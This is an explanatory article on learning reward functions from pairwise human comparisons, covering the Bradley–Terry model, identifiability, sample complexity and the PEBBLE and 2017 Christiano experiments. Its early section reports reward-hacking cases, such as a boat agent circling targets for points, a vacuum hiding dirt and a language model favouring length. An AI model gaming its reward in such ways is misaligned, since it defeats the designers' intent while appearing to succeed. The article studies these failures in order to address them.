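# Preference-based reinforcement learning from pairwise human comparisons, and how it ties abstract values to behaviour

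## What problem does learning from comparisons solve?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to do tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. The program tries things, and a person, called the labeller, watches two stretches of its behaviour and picks the better one. Each pair with its answer is called a comparison. From many comparisons, an algorithm fits a function that scores behaviour. This function, now usually a neural network, is called the reward model, and the program trains to get high scores from it.

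Labellers can judge which of two behaviours is fairer or safer, as well as which is better. The reward model trained on those judgements then becomes a working definition of fairness or safety in that task. Fairness and safety are values, meaning named abstract standards for behaviour.

### An agent acting in steps

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a route planner, observes its situation, acts, observes what happened and acts again. The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each starting state, a reward function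 that gives a number to every step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model driving across a city by treating each stretch of road as a state and the choice of the next stretch as an action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "turn left here". Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, which here is a route. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. On a short trip,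 one can leave γ out.

In their example, the driver can go through the centre or take the highway. If the reward is minus the travel time, the centre is better, with a return of −1.8 against −2.1 for the highway. If the reward is minus the fuel burnt, the highway is better, with −1.2 against −2.0, even though the roads and the car are the same. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so the reward function has to include whatever the designer cares about.

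### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known failure, in which researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles knocking them over. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Scoring by targets might have worked on a course without a lagoon, so a designer who checks the formula without considering the environment can easily miss the problem.

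Designers often have little choice but to reward a stand-in for the real goal. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that rewarding only success gives them nothing to learn from, so designers reward game score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters. In the battle game StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damage let enemy shields recover so that they could damage them again.

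Bad behaviour does not always mean a bad reward, though. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, describes a toy world with pits. With a reward of +5 for falling in, the agent headed for a pit even though the best policy avoided it, because the agent had not been trained enough. Above a reward of about 7.8, going into a pit becomes the best policy, and at +20 the agent learned to jump in on all ten runs. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. Telling them apart required calculating the optimal policy, which is rarely feasible outside a toy world.

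*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists exploits of this kind as one of four difficulties with designing rewards. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt so that its camera no longer sees any. Rewards also often have to guide the agent as well as define the goal, and these two purposes interfere with each other. Some outcomes ought to be ruled out entirely, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms. And when several aims compete, someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of cancer treatment that combines the last two problems by assigning a reward of −60 to the death of the patient. That number determines how much success elsewhere can make up for a death, and it is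 hard to justify choosing −60 over −600.

In practice, designers write a reward, train on it, look at the result and patch the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this process slow and ad hoc, and says it requires expertise that most people who know the task lack. Having a language model write the reward does not remove the difficulty. In *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, a humanoid trained to deliver a package did so by kicking or throwing it, both with rewards from human designers and with rewards from a language model.

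### Why "fair" is harder still

In these cases, designers could at least check the reward against a clear outcome, such as whether the boat finished the race. Fairness has no such outcome, so a designer who writes a formula for it may not notice that the formula is wrong.

The meaning of fairness also depends on the setting. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention two readings: balanced give and take, and an equal distribution of workload. Suppose a program schedules shifts for two nurses, one of whom covered three of the other's shifts last month. Under equal workload, the program would split this month's shifts evenly, but under give and take it would assign fewer to the nurse who did the covering. A formula for either reading would penalise the schedule that the other rewards. The give-and-take formula also works only if the state includes last month's favours, which a designer thinking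 of equal workload would probably leave out.

People often know which of two schedules is fairer, even when they could not score either one for fairness. Fürnkranz and colleagues make the same point with football: a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much. The problem is how to ask people for this kind of knowledge.

### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

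One way to specify a goal is to ask people to demonstrate it. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. It suits tasks that people do well but cannot easily describe. It is less useful for tasks that people cannot do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of moving a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Wirth and colleagues note that because all the trajectories come from the expert, the method gets no feedback on new behaviour and so cannot improve on the demonstrations.

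A deeper problem is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one the expert followed. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. And two substantively different reward functions may still make the same behaviour optimal in the situations observed.

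Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate that last reason with a single state and three actions, a, b and c. The expert always chooses a. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for a, b and c would explain this, and so would 10, 0 and 9. An observer therefore cannot learn whether the expert prefers b to c, however many of these choices they see.

This gap doesn't matter if the agent only ever has to act optimally in that same state. Skalse and colleagues point out that any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is then good enough. But if a road closes and a is no longer available, an agent maximising one of these rewards will choose b, while an agent maximising the other will choose c. The gap seems especially awkward for a value like safety, because a careful driver's trips contain very little information about which of two accidents would be worse.

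An imperfect expert reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. Someone who sometimes takes b by mistake but hardly ever takes c shows that they rank b above c. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which demonstrations narrow down the reward further if the expert makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. The result depends on people making mistakes in that pattern.

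People are not very good at giving scores, although a labeller's ratings of a, b and c from 0 to 100 would contain both their order and the distances between them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 online workers, on tasks such as judging the areas of circles, the distances between cities and the relevance of search results. Some workers gave numbers, and the rest saw the items in pairs and picked the larger or better one. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings and counted errors in both groups. Comparing was faster and more accurate in all seven tasks. For city distances, workers who compared had an error rate of 17 percent and a median time of 84 seconds, against 46 percent and 305 seconds for those who gave numbers.

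Scores produced worse orderings than comparisons did, which suggests that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one privately. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation from psychology in *Reward Learning with Trees*: a person who gives scores has to hold a scale in memory, and the scale drifts.

These results support comparisons less strongly for values than for circles. Two of the seven tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, had no correct answer, so the researchers measured disagreement between workers instead. Workers disagreed only slightly less when comparing than when scoring, at 29 percent against 31 for taglines and 22 against 27 for search results. Judging fairness seems more like rating taglines than estimating distances. A single comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a score can carry several, so Shah and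 colleagues conclude that comparing is the better method only if its errors are rare enough. They suggest testing this on a few items with known answers, but there may be no such items for fairness.

Still, comparisons have an advantage that does not depend on error rates. The labeller only needs to recognise better behaviour, not perform it or score it, and can judge trajectories that no expert would demonstrate. To find out how b compares with c, one can ask the labeller. Christiano and colleagues also point out that an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score as it happens, while a reward model fitted to a modest number of answers can score all of it.

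Comparisons show which option a labeller prefers, but not by how much. Suppose the labeller prefers a to b and b to c, and the agent must choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. If a, b and c have rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the agent should take b, since the gamble averages 5. If b's reward is only 1, it should gamble. Both sets of rewards fit the labeller's answers, so the order alone doesn't determine the right choice when outcomes are uncertain, a limit that Skalse and colleagues state in general form. Inferring the size of the differences requires the further assumption that people disagree or waver more often when two options are close. Wirth and colleagues also observe that when the labeller prefers one whole trajectory to another, the algorithm still has to work out which steps made the difference.

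### A short history

The statistical assumption that links preferences to distances is older than reinforcement learning. Most current work takes it from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning pairwise results into scores. Preference-based reinforcement learning took shape as a field in the early 2010s. The 2012 framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues drew on chess, where commentators have long marked moves as blunders or as excellent without giving them numbers. Experiments from those years used small problems and hand-picked features. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced those features with deep neural networks and trained agents on video games and simulated robots using comparisons made by non-experts.

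Developers of language models then adopted the approach, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, with labellers comparing pieces of text. The earlier problem with rewards remained. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. In robotics, the labeller is no longer always human, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses models that process both images and text to judge the attempts of a simulated robot arm. The reasons for using preferences have changed little. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) still cite avoiding hand-designed rewards and expert demonstrations.

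### Two tasks

Learning a value from comparisons involves two tasks. The first is to fit a reward model to people's judgements, which succeeds when the model predicts how labellers will answer on pairs it was not fitted to. The second is to make that reward stand for a named value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a value is only a label until judgements about which behaviour is more in line with it give it a meaning in a particular task. Accurate prediction cannot show whether those judgements supply the intended meaning. For example, if the people comparing the nurses' schedules for fairness always choose the one with the longer explanation, a function that counts words will predict every answer they give.

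## How does a set of comparisons become a reward function?

Learning how far apart two returns are requires assuming that labellers choose less consistently when the returns are close. The Bradley–Terry model expresses this assumption as a formula.

### From noisy judgements to a formula

Suppose a labeller compares two trajectories, A and B, which have returns G(A) and G(B) by the labeller's own standard. The labeller perceives each return with its own random error and chooses the trajectory whose perceived return is larger. They choose A unless the errors favour B by more than G(A) − G(B), so the probability of choosing A depends only on that difference and on the distribution of the errors.

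The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this picture in 1927, with errors that follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reviews the kinds of error that lead to Bradley–Terry instead. The most notable is the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. Gaussian errors make sense if an impression averages many small stimuli, and Gumbel errors if the strongest stimulus determines the impression.

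With Gumbel errors, the probability that B's perceived return falls below some number x is exp(−exp(G(B) − x)), where exp means e raised to a power. To find how often A wins, multiply this by the probability density of A's perceived return at x, which is exp(G(A) − x) · exp(−exp(G(A) − x)), and integrate over all x. The two double exponentials merge into one, and the integral comes to

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))).

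Dividing top and bottom by exp(G(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in returns, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the returns are equal. If the returns are 2 and 1, the difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.731. A difference of 3 gives 0.953, and a difference of 6 gives 0.998.

With Gaussian errors of the same spread, the probability of preferring a return of 2 to a return of 1 would be 0.709, instead of the logistic model's 0.731. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

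The formula implies that odds multiply, which one can check against real answers. If A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the odds of preferring A to B are 2.72 to 1, and so are the odds of preferring B to C. The odds of preferring A to C must then be 7.39 to 1, a probability of 0.881. No assignment of returns can make the model fit a labeller who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

To apply this to an agent's behaviour, Christiano and colleagues replace G(A) with the sum of the reward model's outputs over the steps of A. They leave out the discount factor, which assumes that the labeller doesn't care when in the segment something happens. This assumption seems harmless for their segments, which last one or two seconds, but less so for a month of nursing shifts.

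### The loss and its gradient

Nobody knows the true returns, so the algorithm looks for a reward function that makes the labellers' answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, let p be the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A, and let y be 1 if they did and 0 if they chose B. The loss is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

With returns of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the labeller chose A, and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if they chose B. The total loss is the sum of these losses over all comparisons.

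Training uses the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the difference in returns changes. It equals p − y. If the labeller chose A, the gradient is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269, so widening the gap between A and B reduces the loss. If they chose B, the gradient is +0.731, which pushes the returns together almost three times as hard. The model therefore changes most when an answer contradicts its prediction, and hardly changes when it has already predicted the answer with confidence.

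This makes the fit sensitive to careless mistakes on easy pairs. If A's predicted return is 10 higher and the labeller clicks on B by accident, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume the labeller answers at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 0.05, so the loss from one comparison never exceeds about 3.

### How credit reaches single steps

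The labeller judges a whole trajectory, but the agent needs a reward for each step. Because the return is a sum, every step in A receives the same gradient of −0.269, and every step in B receives +0.269. (With discounting, later steps receive less.)

Suppose both trajectories have four steps and the reward model is a table with a separate entry for each step. An update with a step size of 0.1 raises each of A's four rewards by 0.027 and lowers each of B's by the same amount. The difference in returns grows from 1 to 1.215, and the predicted probability rises from 0.731 to 0.771. All four steps in A gain equally, even if the labeller chose A because of only one of them.

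Other comparisons are needed to determine which step deserved the credit. Suppose route A crosses a bridge and passes a park, while route B crosses the same bridge and passes a school. The bridge gains 0.027 from one route and loses it from the other, so its reward doesn't change, while the park's goes up and the school's goes down. But if every route past the school also goes through a tunnel, comparing routes can only reveal the sum of the school's and the tunnel's rewards. A neural network will still split that sum somehow, but the split depends on the network rather than on the labeller's answers, because changing the weights to lower one reward also lowers the rewards of steps with similar inputs.

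Bewley and colleagues assign credit in two stages. They first fit a single return to each trajectory, ignoring what happened inside it. A decision tree then groups the steps by their features. Each group's reward is an average of the trajectories' returns per step, weighted by the time each trajectory spent in that group. This is crude, but earlier work on the method found it more robust than several more sophisticated alternatives.

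*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the credit problem can greatly increase the amount of data an agent needs. In a two-step task constructed for the paper, the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if the agent sees only the total reward, but quadratically if it sees a reward for each step. This task is a worst case. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards under certain conditions and extends to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

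### Ties

When labellers judge two trajectories equally good, Christiano and colleagues record the answer as y = 0.5. With returns of 2 and 1, the gradient is then 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231, which pulls the returns together. Labellers could also say they were unable to compare the two segments, and the researchers then dropped the pair. This distinction seems worth keeping when the question is about a value, because a labeller who can't compare the fairness of two schedules hasn't judged them equally fair.

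The Bradley–Terry formula has no probability for a tie, so recording one as half a win each is a workaround. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a number θ, at least 1, for how readily the labeller calls a tie:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + θ exp(G(B))).

Swapping A and B gives the probability of preferring B, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Setting θ to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. If θ is 2 and A and B have returns of 2 and 1, the labeller prefers A 57.6 percent of the time, prefers B 15.5 percent and calls a tie 26.9 percent.

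Many datasets require labellers to choose one option even when they see no difference. Liu and colleagues assume that labellers pick at random in these cases, and prove that fitting Bradley–Terry to the dataset underestimates differences in returns. In the example, A wins 71.0 percent of the time when labellers break ties at random, and the fitted difference is 0.90 instead of 1. Recording ties as y = 0.5 has the same effect, because it gives the same loss, on average, as picking at random.

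Throwing ties away is no safer, and in the same example would give a fitted difference of 1.31. Under a rival tie model, by Davidson, throwing ties away does no harm, because the model keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in Bradley–Terry. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) sets out both models. Which one suits human labellers is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues could not test theirs on human ties because so few datasets include them, so they used language models as labellers.

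### What the comparisons leave open

Even with unlimited answers from labellers who behave exactly as the model assumes, many reward functions fit equally well. The simplest reason is that the formula uses only differences in returns. Adding 100 to every trajectory's return doesn't change any prediction, so any method has to set the zero point by convention.

Adding a constant to every step's reward changes the predicted preferences when trajectories differ in length. If A has ten steps and B has six, adding 0.5 to each step raises A's return by 5 and B's by 3, so the difference between them changes by 2. If the compared trajectories or segments all have the same length, the constant cancels and the answers contain no information about it. It can still affect the agent's behaviour later, because a positive constant rewards the agent for taking more steps and a negative one rewards it for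 finishing early.

Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the reward model's output so that it has an average of zero and a constant spread. Bewley and colleagues instead require the estimated returns to be all positive or all negative, to make training and interpretation easier. Both conventions are reasonable, but in a task where the agent can choose when to stop, the choice of convention changes what the agent is trained to do.

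The scale of the returns is known only relative to the labeller's errors, because doubling every return and every error leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bradley–Terry follows if the difference between two scores has a logistic distribution with its scale fixed at one, a convention that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit. A fitted difference of 2 is therefore twice that unit of noise. Two labellers with identical standards will produce different scales if one is more careless, which becomes a problem when a designer wants to add up rewards for several values.

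If a labeller compares A and B four times and prefers A three times, the best-fitting reward difference between A and B is ln 3, or 1.10. Nine wins out of ten give ln 9, or 2.20. Ten out of ten give no finite answer, because a larger difference always fits better. The total loss falls from 0.067 at a difference of 5 to 0.0005 at a difference of 10. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes the same problem in terms of fitted probabilities that reach exactly 0 or 1.

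Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can determine a reward function more fully than noiseless ones, though this depends on unlimited data and on errors that exactly follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Perfectly consistent answers are common in research because many experiments use a simulated labeller, a program that always picks the trajectory with the higher true return. Something other than the data then has to stop the scale from growing. Christiano and colleagues penalise large weights in the network and adjust the penalty so that the loss on comparisons held back from training stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. When the labels are perfectly consistent, the fitted scale then depends more on the penalty than on the task.

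Different step rewards can also add up to the same returns. If every trajectory goes from a start to a midpoint to an end, step rewards of 1 and 1 give the same return as 2 and 0. Potential shaping generalizes this by assigning each state s a number Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the amount added on entering each intermediate state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only the terms for the first and last states remain, so differences in return between whole trajectories stay the same if Φ is the same at every starting state and zero at the end.

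Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between whole trajectories cannot resolve this ambiguity. Comparisons between segments of every length, including single steps, can resolve it, because a labeller could then judge the two steps in the example separately. The ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy in the same environment, because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It matters more to someone who reads the step rewards to find out which action was unfair, since one reward function might penalise only the first step and another only the second, even though both fit every comparison of whole trajectories.

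The comparisons also don't determine rewards for steps that no trajectory could reach. If a road was closed while the labellers compared routes, their answers don't constrain the reward for taking it once it reopens.

### Why the comparisons have to connect

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model requires comparisons that link all the trajectories, either directly or through other trajectories. If labellers only compare city routes with city routes and highway routes with highway routes, adding 100 to the reward of every city route doesn't change the model's predictions for those comparisons. The labellers' answers therefore can't show whether city or highway routes are better.

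*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a connected set of trajectories can still lack finite estimates. If labellers always prefer A to B and B to C, the three are connected, but the estimated differences in return grow without limit. The mathematician Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the estimates are finite exactly when every way of dividing the trajectories into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. In this example, a single answer preferring C to A would be enough. A perfectly consistent labeller who never calls a tie cannot meet this condition, so the method needs some contradictory answers to produce finite returns.

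In practice, labellers rarely see the same trajectory many times, and the reward model connects the comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from pedestrians, a comparison between two routes also gives information about other routes with those features. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that the differences in features between compared options then play the role of the lines. If the two routes in every pair involve equal amounts of night driving, the weight on night driving stays unknown, however many pairs the labellers judge.

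### How the error shrinks

For a single pair, the uncertainty in the fitted difference in returns is roughly 1 divided by the square root of np(1 − p), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that a person prefers the first option. With true returns of 2 and 1, the uncertainty is about 0.23 after a hundred comparisons and half that after four hundred.

Pairs that are far apart in reward give much less information about the size of the gap. If the true difference is 6, a hundred comparisons leave an uncertainty of about 2, because the labeller hardly ever picks the worse option. For neural networks, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also recommends comparing options that are fairly close in reward. It proves that, with enough comparisons, the fitted reward approaches the true one up to an added constant.

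Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out the best possible accuracy for d items and n comparisons. If the comparisons connect the items well, the typical error per item is proportional to the square root of d/n, so twice as many items need about twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy. No method can improve on this rate, and maximising the likelihood achieves it. The result requires a known limit on how far apart the true returns can be, because without one the error has no upper bound. The error of estimates made from numerical scores follows the same rate.

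The accuracy of the estimated reward difference between two trajectories depends on how comparisons connect them. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire. The main part of the error in the estimated difference grows with the square root of the electrical resistance between the two trajectories. If each wire has a resistance of 1 and labellers compare A and B directly a hundred times, the resistance between them is 0.01. If A and B are connected only by a chain of five pairs with a hundred comparisons each, the resistance is 0.05 and this part of the error is about 2.2 times as large. A second, identical chain between A and B would halve the resistance. The error also includes a term that depends on the whole network and is large when only a few comparisons join two big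 groups of trajectories.

Han and colleagues also show that labellers need to compare only a small share of the possible pairs. If a program picks pairs at random, it is enough to compare each trajectory with a number of others that grows somewhat faster than the square of the logarithm of the total number of trajectories. That square is about 48 for a thousand trajectories and 191 for a million. Some pairs can be far more likely to be picked than others, as long as the least likely pair is still likely enough to meet this condition. Earlier work they cite shows that when all pairs are equally likely, growth in proportion to the logarithm itself is enough.

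For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, Zhu and colleagues prove that the error again shrinks with the square root of d/n. The same holds when labellers compare whole trajectories, with each feature summed over the steps. But their result measures error only in the directions in which the compared options differed. So a reward model could have a very small error by this measure and still be badly wrong about behaviour that labellers rarely saw.

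### Ranked lists

A labeller can also rank several trajectories instead of choosing between two. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best trajectory, then the best of those left, until none remain. If trajectories A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking A first is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.665. The probability of then picking B over C is 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.486. With two trajectories, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. Researchers can also split a ranking into all the pairs it implies and fit Bradley–Terry to those. Zhu and colleagues show that this also converges on the right reward, though with more variance in large samples. Whether the difference matters in practice is less clear. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* fitted both versions to a model's rankings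 of three, four or five images from simulated robot tasks. In each task, Plackett–Luce matched or beat the other methods on average for at least one list length, but researchers would have to find the right length for each task. People also struggle with long lists, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of at most seven options.

### When the data miss the behaviour that matters

An agent looks for behaviour with the highest predicted reward, but the highest predictions can be the least reliable. Suppose labellers have compared three routes thousands of times and a fourth route only once, and the fourth happened to win that comparison. The best fit gives the fourth route the highest return the method allows, so the agent takes it. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however many comparisons there are. In their example, an agent chooses between four actions,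 and picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward.

Zhu and colleagues address this by being pessimistic about whatever the data cover poorly. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that is reasonably consistent with the answers, scores each policy using the one that rates it lowest, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the same four-action problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. The exact procedure may not carry over to neural networks, but they suggest that the common practice of penalising a language model for moving too far from its starting point during training works for a similar reason.

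Pessimistic methods still need data on good behaviour. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) study learning from a fixed set of comparisons in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They show that an algorithm can find a policy as good as any target policy from a manageable number of comparisons, provided the data cover what the target policy does. They also prove that some condition of this kind is necessary.

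When labellers judge whole trajectories, the data have to cover whole trajectories. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this makes the problem strictly harder than ordinary learning from fixed data, where covering the individual steps is enough. If a route has ten junctions and the drivers who produced the data took the best turn half the time at each one, every good turn appears in half of the trips, but only one trip in 1,024 takes all ten.

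The difficulty grows if labellers care about something other than a sum of step rewards. For example, the fairness of a month's shifts might depend on the gap between two nurses' totals, which can't be determined from a single shift unless the state keeps a running count. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that when the objective is not a simple sum, learning it from judgements of whole trajectories may take an impractical amount of data.

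Collecting new trajectories during training can fill the gaps, but only if the agent goes where the gaps are. Chen and colleagues show that with feedback on whole trajectories, fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can, in the worst case, fail no matter how much data is collected, because a wrong reward model can keep the agent in a region where new trajectories never reveal the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the reward and future returns together and favouring the most optimistic estimates that fit the data, so that the agent tries behaviour it has little data on.

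## How does the learned reward train an agent, and how many comparisons does it take?

Once the reward model is fitted, the agent can practise without a labeller watching. As the agent improves, though, it starts to behave in ways that no labeller has judged. Most systems therefore alternate between training the agent and asking labellers for more comparisons.

### The training loop

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, describe a version of this loop that many later methods build on. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, it goes as follows, with the settings that Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) used in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*:

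1. The agent acts. A memory called the replay buffer stores the state, the action, the next state and the reward that the model currently predicts for each step.
2. Every 20,000 steps, the program picks ten pairs of segments from the buffer. Each segment is 50 steps long.
3. The labeller chooses the better segment in each pair.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far, by minimising the cross-entropy loss.
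5. The program recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer with the new model.
6. The agent improves its policy using batches of stored steps, and the loop starts again.

In this case a simulated labeller makes the comparisons, and the budget of 100 runs out after ten rounds. By then the labeller has judged at most 10,000 steps of behaviour. The reward model then stays fixed while the agent continues training.

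To improve its policy, the agent learns a value function, which predicts the return from taking a given action in a given state. (This is unrelated to values such as fairness.) Suppose the reward model gives a step 0.5, the discount factor is 0.99, and the value function predicts a return of 10 from the next state onwards. The agent moves its prediction for the current step towards 0.5 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.4, and shifts its policy towards actions with higher predictions. If refitting lowers the step's reward to 0.2, the target becomes 10.1. Without the recalculation in step 5, the agent would keep learning from the outdated 10.4.

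An untrained robot moves mostly at random, so a labeller would have little reason to prefer one behaviour over another in the first round of comparisons. Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent explore beforehand, rewarding it for reaching states far from those it has already visited.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran acting, labelling and fitting at the same time. Labellers compared clips of one to two seconds. The reward model was an ensemble of three neural networks, each fitted to its own random resample of the answers, and the program averaged their normalised outputs. The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agents that learned from comparisons, but used it to measure the results, generate simulated answers and train other agents as a benchmark. They also blacked out the score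 on the game screens so that the reward model could not learn to read it.

Contractors did most of the labelling, following written instructions that defined good behaviour. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. The benchmark experiments therefore test whether people can pass on a goal that someone has already put into words, which is probably easier than judging fairness.

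For the robots, training with 700 comparisons came close to matching training on the true reward. Human answers were usually slightly less useful than simulated ones, and at worst about half as efficient. One of the authors, rather than a contractor, labelled two of the eight tasks. With 1,400 simulated answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guided agents earlier by rewarding behaviour that usually leads to reward later. On the Ant task, human answers clearly beat simulated ones. Labellers had been asked to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

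Results on the Atari games were more mixed. Training on 5,500 human answers per game often worked about as well as training on 3,300 simulated ones. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the true reward, which is the game's score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learned little from the score, but labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result from human answers comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be luck.

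The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. They themselves gave 900 answers in under an hour, which taught Hopper to do backflips and land upright each time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers.

### Reusing old experience

Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that rely on fresh behaviour because these cope better with a reward that keeps changing, but they need far more practice than algorithms that reuse old behaviour. Lee and colleagues recalculate the rewards for old behaviour as the learned reward changes, so their agent can learn from everything it has done. On three simulated walking and running tasks, it needed 1,400 simulated comparisons to match the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. With up to 2,100 comparisons, a reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method still did worse than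 its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

Lee and colleagues also taught Hopper to do a backflip, using 50 of their own answers. That is far fewer than 900, although the two papers did not score their backflips on a common scale. Another of their experiments shows why asking people can be worth the extra effort. An agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on only one leg, but after 200 answers from the researchers, it walked on both.

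### Which pairs to ask about

Since each answer takes a person's time, it seems sensible to ask about pairs for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. For example, this rule favours a pair for which the networks put the probability of preferring the first segment at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 over a pair for which all three put it at 0.9. Another common rule picks pairs whose predicted probability is close to 0.5.

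These rules don't always help. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing comparisons by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing at random. Lee and colleagues found that both rules helped a four-legged robot learn to walk but did not improve performance on two simpler tasks.

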